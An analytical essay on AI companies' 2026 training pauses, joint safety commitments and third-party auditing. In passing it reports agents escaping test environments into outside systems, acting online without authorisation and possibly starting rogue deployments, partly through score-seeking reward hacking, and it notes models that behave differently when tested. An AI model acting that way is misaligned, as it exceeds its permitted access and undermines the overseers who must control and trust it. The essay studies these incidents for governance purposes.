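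Anthropic delayed only the release, so it could keep using the model and training others. It gave up about two months of sales to the general public, though it hasn't said how much money that was. Competitors apparently didn't catch up in that time. According to The Next Web, Fable 5 topped every major benchmark when it came out and briefly made Anthropic the clear leader among publicly available models.

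Withholding a model is also the kind of restraint that achieves the most when one company does it alone, because the first dangerous model adds far more risk than the fifth, as in the earlier example of unguarded models and biological weapons. If no other company had a model as good at hacking as Mythos, withholding it kept that ability from nearly all attackers for as long as the lead lasted. The same decision would have protected far fewer people if another company was already selling an equivalent model.

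Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI was also releasing some models to selected partners first. This looks like Amodei's race to the top, but it is hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed. OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful with Astra, and both companies were dealing with a voluntary government review of new models.

### The summer pauses

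The July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, also affected four other services that OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune (2026). Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI brought in afterwards, attributed the behaviour to models seeking a high score on their task and found no sign of a longer-term scheme. This explanation gave OpenAI a reason to examine training, since models learn to pursue high scores during reinforcement learning.

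OpenAI first paused all runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it looked for evidence of alignment in smaller ones. Many Astra workloads also had to wait until engineers moved them to better-protected environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

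OpenAI's framework explains only part of this. Under its rules for a possible Critical model, OpenAI imposed its strictest security on Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. This expensive if-then commitment worked roughly as its inventors had hoped. But a different model was responsible for the break-in, and the framework had no threshold for misaligned behaviour that would have triggered a pause, so OpenAI had to improvise one.

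OpenAI said the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It seems to have lost few customers. Astra was on sale by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that people were using it so heavily that OpenAI, which was short of computing power, had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

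Anthropic at first responded publicly by distinguishing itself from OpenAI. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. After the announcement, it argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one.

Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that, after incidents it had made public in July, the company stopped training unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly suspended its own. Most of the training had resumed by 1 September, but some environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed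 them or installed better monitoring.

Anthropic's two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The August one was about whether the models' capabilities called for a pause, while the September one described repairs after particular incidents. Still, a reader in mid-August would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had slowed down and Anthropic hadn't.

In the assurance game, labs hold back when they are confident that their rivals are holding back too. In this case, two rivals slowed parts of their training at about the same time, but each told the public only after most of its pause was over. Unless executives learned of them privately, neither pause could have reassured other companies while it was happening, and neither was the kind of clear first move that Irving hoped others would follow.

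According to Axios, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy to make its repairs, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet specific security criteria before returning to its old work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dates the start of these moves to April, before the July disclosures, so the incidents can't have been the only cause.

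### OpenAI stops again

OpenAI's second pause followed the escape of 20 September, in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI later said the pause lasted from that day to 1 October. It announced the pause publicly on about 25 September, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the statement came hours after the company disclosed other incidents from the summer. In one, an agent found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

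The escape also tested a promise OpenAI had made a month earlier, in August. If its monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Unauthorised internet access seems to be such a breach, yet OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The automatic shutdown it introduced afterwards is a good remedy because it doesn't depend on people following the rule under pressure.

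This pause went further than the summer one because it covered evaluation as well as training. OpenAI also announced it while it was still in force and without an end date, which gave rivals a chance to reciprocate, but there is no clear sign that any did. Altman had told his staff earlier in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies, though Siddiqui noted that agreement might be hard to reach. The pause lasted only eleven days, which left competitors little time to decide.

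Anthropic had once hoped that a company's restraint would help persuade governments to act, but President Trump told reporters that week that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. He did agree with China's president to share information about AI dangers, and a few days later the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading companies. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI's pause influenced either step.

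### Anthropic's November delays

The summer and autumn pauses all followed incidents. A company whose models are attacking other people's computers has selfish reasons to stop, including lawsuits, angry customers and the danger to its own systems. Such a pause is weak evidence that a company will make sacrifices for the public when its rivals don't. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei described the November decision as proactive, with no security incident or credible concern of one behind it, which would make it stronger evidence.

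Amodei announced several measures in the same essay, including a six-week delay to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic moved the start of this stage for its next model from November to January at the earliest, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). It may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Some coverage conflated these measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the delay as applying to a model's release.

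Anthropic's pause in general releases has a different cause and no fixed length. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei says the company had delayed some launches because its classifiers against misuse weren't yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of one model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring. The internal restriction may matter most of the three for automated research, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

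Anthropic addressed that danger with an experimental waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. The burden is light, because if Anthropic trained three such models a year, it would go without the newest one in this research for 42 days in total, and its researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. Amodei has proposed perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry, so Anthropic is prepared to wait about a fifth as long alone as it would together with its rivals. The difference roughly indicates how much the company thinks competition constrains it.

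Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months. Most came from teams that train and run the models, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following them. These transfers could slow Anthropic's capability research for longer than the six weeks, and they are harder to reverse than a postponed start date.

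The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, which is some evidence against the view that a listed company can't afford to slow down. But share prices move for many reasons, especially less than two weeks after a company starts trading, and Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. Investors may also have thought that a six-week delay would do little harm to profits, or that it would make a costly accident less likely.

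OpenAI replied within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and didn't announce a matching delay. OpenAI had paused two months earlier, so it could argue that it had already done its share. Judging by the first week, Anthropic's example led to agreement about what everyone should do but didn't change OpenAI's conduct.

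### Whether rivals gained

None of the companies has published figures showing how much ground it lost. A rough estimate is possible because frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival keeps going at full speed and each week of pause shortens the lead by a week, a company 13 weeks ahead would still lead by 11 weeks after a two-week pause and by 7 weeks after a six-week delay. That company could go through any one of the 2026 training pauses and still lead, but a company only a month ahead would lose first place during a six-week delay.

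The real losses were probably smaller, because the pauses were partial. If a two-week pause stops half of a company's research, the company loses closer to one week. Researchers can also use the time to plan, analyse earlier results or work on safety, and some of that work makes the next model better. But pauses add up, and OpenAI's two totalled 25 days within about three months, not counting the hold on its largest run, which lasted longer.

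OpenAI's August pause brought losses, but it may also have helped the company keep researchers it needed to compete. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have followed without the pause. If he is right, this supports Amodei's view that the labour market rewards responsible companies, though the reward became this large only after a public scandal and a series of resignations.

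Fudenberg and Koh's model also predicts short pauses like these by a leading firm when the danger is high enough. The cases are evidence against the claim that no company will ever slow down alone. They don't refute Anthropic's February argument, because Karnofsky was worried about a pause that might last for years, and nobody has tried one that long. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

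Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether rivals took advantage when a company slowed down. The evidence is best for Anthropic and OpenAI, which watched each other closely and both slowed down at times. There is very little evidence about what Google, Meta or xAI did during any of the pauses, or whether Chinese developers gained. Even a measured change in the gap between two companies would be hard to interpret, because a model released in October reflects decisions made many months earlier.

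Most of what is known also comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic decided what to pause, when to tell the public and when the safeguards were good enough for them to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan in September that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more positive about the August pause. In her view, pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than a fixed delay.

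By Toner's measure, how Anthropic decides to end its delay matters more than how long the delay lasts. If the company starts training in January, outsiders will want to know what standard of security and alignment it had set and whether it met that standard. If the work isn't finished by then, Anthropic will have to choose between keeping to its schedule and completing its safeguards while its rivals carry on, which would be a much harder test of unilateral restraint than the first six weeks.

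## Joint commitments by groups of companies and governments

Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down separately in 2026, but they also signed three joint agreements on AI safety between late September and early December. AI companies have made such promises since 2023, usually at a government's invitation. A joint promise should be easier to keep than a unilateral one, because a company that accepts a burden can expect its rivals to accept it too. That advantage disappears if important rivals don't sign, or if nobody can tell whether the rivals that signed are complying.

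### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated with them. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined two months later, as The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported. Apple became the sixteenth company to join in 2024. xAI, which Elon Musk had announced only days before the first signing, was not among the sixteen.

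The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, partly with outside testers, and to share what they learned about risks with one another and governments. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights, make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish what each new model could and couldn't do. They also promised to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

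The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than models already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so no company had to change an existing product. The promises had no deadlines, and the government appointed nobody to check compliance. A company that broke its word risked mainly bad publicity, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about their practices. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that public evidence of compliance was patchy.

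The commitments were supposed to last until regulations covering much the same subjects came into force. In October 2023, Biden took a step towards such regulation by issuing an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The Frontier Model Forum

In one of the 2023 commitments, companies agreed to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Five days after the first signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that funds safety research and publishes guidance on topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

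Shared standards could make the companies' frameworks easier to compare. If all the companies used the same test, each would find it harder to make a model look safe by testing it lightly, and its rivals could judge its results more easily. The Forum can recommend such a test but can't require companies to use it.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This kind of cooperation needs little enforcement. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a company that warns its rivals gives up little and can expect a warning in return. A public disaster involving any company's model would also hurt the whole industry.

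Companies have much more to lose by revealing how quickly they are automating their own research, so the Forum is better suited to helping them deal with shared threats, such as hackers, than to helping them trust one another.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed, along with companies from France, South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu AI was the only signatory from mainland China; DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. Nvidia and a few other companies joined later.

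This agreement went much further than the 2023 one. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. It would explain how it chose the thresholds, check how close its models were to them, and continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. It also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the thresholds.

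The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish frameworks that put this into practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. Of the other thirteen original signatories, seven had published one by December 2025, most of them within days of the Paris summit. The other six faced no penalty. Still, the deadline seems to have worked on about half of the companies that had not already published a framework, partly because anyone could check whether they had.

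The promise to stop is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. A company could keep this promise by setting its threshold for intolerable risk at a level it never expected to reach. The signatories were supposed to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their governments "as appropriate". More than two dozen governments also agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds, but the Paris summit produced none.

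Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. The company no longer promises to stop if it can't meet its own recommendations for containing the risk from automated research, whereas the Seoul promise has no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. Anthropic could reply that Seoul left each company free to define an intolerable risk, and that crossing a capability threshold isn't the same as reaching one. That may be right, but it would mean the Seoul promise never bound the company to much. OpenAI's clause for relaxing its safeguards when a rival lacks them raises the same difficulty. When Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, most of the public argument was about whether it had broken faith with its own policy. Hardly anyone invoked the Seoul promise, so it could do little to strengthen the company's own commitment.

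### The White House accord of September 2026

Six companies signed an agreement with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but that neither company signed.

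The agreement goes by two names. Stan gives its title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's term for all AI. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are almost certainly the same document, because the date, signatories and four points match, and reports under both names reproduce or link to pages that Trump posted on Truth Social. When the White House announced deadlines for "the Accord" in December, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* described them as deadlines for the Joint Commitment.

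Zuckerberg was the main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a state dinner for China's president the week before. Stan recounts that Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at the dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. The companies therefore largely wrote their own rules, which probably explains why six competitors could agree in about a week.

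#### The four points

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Internal controls** to monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
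2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

Large banks manage risk in a similar way, with separate people to run the controls, check them and oversee the checking. If one layer fails, another may catch the mistake. For example, a team whose only job was to confirm that Anthropic's controls were running everywhere might have noticed much sooner that the company's biological weapons classifiers were off for contractors.

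Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. OpenAI's board had a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic already used outside reviewers. But most companies had scored zero on internal audit in SaferAI's grading, so the accord addresses a weakness. Nvidia and xAI may have the most to add, since both had left several common elements out of their frameworks.

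A committee doesn't guarantee that a company will listen to warnings. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI had its board committee throughout. A committee's independence is also hard to achieve at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and so has the final say over who sits on the board.

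None of the four points sets a level of danger at which a company has to stop, so on this question the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments. A company could discover through excellent controls that its model was extremely dangerous and keep training it without breaking the accord. The signatories also did not agree to limit their pace, although the others had an unusually good opportunity to join OpenAI in doing so. OpenAI was in the middle of its second training pause when Brockman signed, and the heads of its main American rivals were at the same table. Altman said in a television interview that day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model".

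#### Deadlines and oversight

The September text had no timetable. The companies agreed to one on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
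- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The board meeting is the least firm of these. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by the end of January. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet the deadline, and still have no audit a year later.

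The order of the steps is also a little odd. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have no agreed standard to audit against, though that could be useful if it lets them influence the standards. Each company sets its own internal standards, so passing an audit at one company might mean much less than passing at another. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, the same job that four companies gave the Frontier Model Forum in 2023.

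Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which calls itself the Super Intelligence Force. He and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle the technology. It closes around 12 February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' last deadline, so officials should know by then which companies have met their deadlines.

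The task force is also building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It had already dealt with an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action would "not be tolerated", but did not explain how they would respond to either. The members discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

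#### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it, Duball notes. The accord creates no legal duties, and it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, according to LaCasse. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, but left out the FTC. The FTC would normally act if a company deceived the public about its safety practices, though its omission may mean nothing.

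The accord carries no penalty, but the companies still have some reason to comply. All six want the administration's goodwill on matters such as chip exports, data centres and government contracts, and a company that visibly failed to hire an auditor would embarrass a president who had praised its "self-policing". This pressure depends on what the president wants. Trump promised on the same day that he would never "stifle" AI, and he described its development as a race with China that has no second place. He is unlikely to punish a company for moving too fast, though he might well punish one for an incident that frightened voters. Companies therefore have much more reason to prevent embarrassing failures than to slow down.

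Supporters see value in an agreement that the whole industry could accept quickly. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

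Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the summer's hacking incidents, and expected such incidents to have more serious consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" could reduce the risks. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted that the pact names no auditors.

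Even some signatories treated the accord as provisional. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and Basu attributes the same phrase to Amodei, who also told reporters that the means of addressing AI's risks were still under discussion. The companies wrote in the accord that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. Pascal's criticism seems right about the race, because separate controls at each company do nothing to reduce what a company loses by slowing down. It is less persuasive about the accord's narrower purpose. Many of the failures in 2026 involved badly configured test environments and unchecked filters, which a competent internal team and an auditor could find.

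### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

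The alerts are the most useful part. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July, other developers were probably running tests with similar weaknesses, and a prompt warning could have helped them check for these. But a company must first decide that an incident is serious, and it may prefer to wait until it has understood or fixed the problem before warning anyone. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disclosed some incidents weeks after they happened. A fixed reporting deadline, such as 72 hours, would leave less room for delay.

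The promise of outside testing is weaker, because the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide against it. It also changes little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already use outside testers and had promised in September to hire auditors. It might matter more for Microsoft, which did not join the September accord.

The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. King Charles had invited developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. LaCasse names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The ten principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", keeping humans in control, protecting the environment and respecting human dignity.

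It is unclear whether the principles are binding, and hard to imagine how anyone would enforce them. A company and its critics could disagree indefinitely about whether a model was "honest by design", because no test would settle the question. The negotiations may still have been worthwhile, though more for the discussion than for the principles they produced. The king described "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", and executives who have argued about a text together may find it easier to negotiate a more demanding one.

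### Which agreements change incentives

None of these agreements sets a penalty for breaking it, but they differ in who takes part and whether anyone could notice a breach.

| Agreement | Who takes part | Who stayed out | Deadline | Who checks | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 American and Canadian-based or British-based companies | xAI, Chinese developers | None | Nobody appointed | Mostly restated existing plans |
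| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later Amazon and Meta | Not open to governments | None | Members | Makes it easier to share warnings |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Most Chinese developers | February 2025 for frameworks | Each company | Led several companies to write frameworks |
| White House accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Internal teams, auditors and boards, with a government working group | Could improve controls, especially at companies with weaker ones |
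| Paris Call, 2026 | 10 companies and 6 countries | Google, Meta, the United States, China | None | Nobody named | Small, mainly through incident alerts |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and others | Unclear | None known | Nobody named | Restates shared values |

The Seoul commitments have the best record so far of changing what companies do, because they set a deadline for a result that anyone could check. The first steps of the September accord share this advantage. In January it should be fairly easy to find out whether a company has hired an auditor and published a roadmap, but harder to judge the quality of either.

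An auditor could also change a company's incentives without any fine. In the prisoner's dilemma with two labs, a lab gained 2 by breaking a promise to be Careful. Suppose that a lab caught cheating would lose 6 because customers and staff would leave. With a 20% chance of being caught, the expected loss is 1.2, so the lab does better by cheating. If an auditor raises that chance to 50%, the expected loss becomes 3, and the lab does better by keeping its promise.

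This works only if people outside the company learn what the auditor found. As Mascellino describes the four points, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and nobody has to publish them. A board might act on a bad report, but customers, employees and rivals can't respond to a report they don't see. Publishing even a short verdict from each auditor would probably strengthen the accord more than adding a fifth layer of controls.

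The promise also has to cover what the labs are tempted to do. The accord would help to catch a company whose monitoring was broken, but not one that raced ahead with working monitoring. Of the six agreements, only Seoul includes a promise to stop, and it lets each company decide when that promise applies. None commits a company to slow down in return for the others agreeing to do the same, so each signatory still faces much the same choice about how fast to develop AI as it did before signing.

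## Auditors and embedded evaluators as a check on commitments

A company that promises to be careful only if its rivals are careful too needs to know whether they are. In the game between two labs, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection was high enough. Real companies can't monitor each other so easily, because most of the evidence is on their internal systems.

They would need to know about models that a rival uses only internally, since such a model can speed up research long before the public sees it. They would also need to know about training runs, because a promise to slow down is largely a promise about when runs start and how big they are. They would need to know which safeguards exist and whether they are switched on. Nobody using Claude through a public product could have noticed that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for contractors. They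 would also need to know how executives made their decisions, including which warnings they rejected.

Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is very hard, socially and legally, for companies to share such details with competitors in private, and that they learn about each other mainly from what they publish. Alternatively, a third party can examine the evidence and report on it. Outsiders can check a developer in five main ways, listed roughly in order of access.

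| Form of checking | What the checker sees | Who chooses and pays | What the checker may publish | What the checker can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published reports | What the company decided to print | Nobody, since anyone can read them | Anything | Omissions and false statements |
| Testing before release | A nearly finished model | The company chooses, and donations fund some testers | Usually a summary | Internal use, company procedures, models that recognise tests |
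| Reviewing an unredacted report | The company's whole argument and some of the evidence | The company chooses, sometimes with its trustees' approval | Conclusions and reasons, minus redactions | Evidence the company didn't collect or share |
| Procedural audit | Records of whether staff followed the rules | The company | Depends on the contract | Bad decisions that followed the correct procedure |
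| Embedded evaluation | Internal systems, records and staff | The company chooses, and payment varies | Findings, minus redactions | Anything outside the agreed access |

### Testing the model and looking inside the company

Published reports are the weakest check. Companies may leave things out, and Cotra thinks their claims about loss of control are still too general to verify or disprove. For now, she would rather have outside investigators produce evidence, as scientists do, than certify what companies have written.

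Testing before release at least gives outsiders access to the model itself. In September 2026, for example, METR published a summary of its independent evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. A misaligned model could do its worst damage inside the company months before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

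Apollo studies whether models scheme against their developers. It was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had a stake in the conclusion. Its main example is still sound, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release.

METR had already tried to examine internal use in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust. It expected that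 to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve this report, and METR considered that an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project without anyone announcing it. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with the companies.

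This candour makes the report more trustworthy, but the missing comparisons limit its use for collective commitments. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, for example, requires somebody to say whose safeguards are better. The option to leave silently is a worse problem, because a company that promises to hold back only while its rivals do needs to know when one of them has stopped cooperating with the assessor.

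### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic has the most detailed published rules for reviewing a company's own risk assessment. Version 3.4 of its policy requires a full external review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would think important, leaving readers of the public version unable to meaningfully decide whether they agree with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make this judgement. Employees who see the full report can complain if they think the public version omits too much.

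Both conditions have to hold, and by early December Anthropic had not publicly identified a highly capable model. The Trust can request a review even if neither condition holds, but thezvi noted in August that the Trust had not requested one for that month's report.

Reviewers must know how to test for dangerous capabilities and how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them.

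Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. Criticism could therefore arrive up to 37 days after the board received the report. The executives have already approved the report by then, and the models are in use throughout. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and Trust consider the report.

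The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. But different organisations may review different sections, so perhaps nobody outside the company will see the whole argument. The reviewers assess the reasoning, say where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything material to a disagreement. They can't reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

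### What the reviews have found

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments at least five times by November 2026, apparently always by agreement rather than because the policy required it. The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

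The clearest disagreement concerned the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had reached the top of most of its tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or 1%.

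Five of the employees surveyed initially gave answers that implied more risk than the others did. Anthropic contacted those five to ask what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, as could the survey's title and framing, which suggested that its purpose was to rule the capability out.

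Anthropic had tried to show that its models couldn't fully automate research. METR's most important objection to this argument was that AI could dramatically speed up progress without doing so, for example if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

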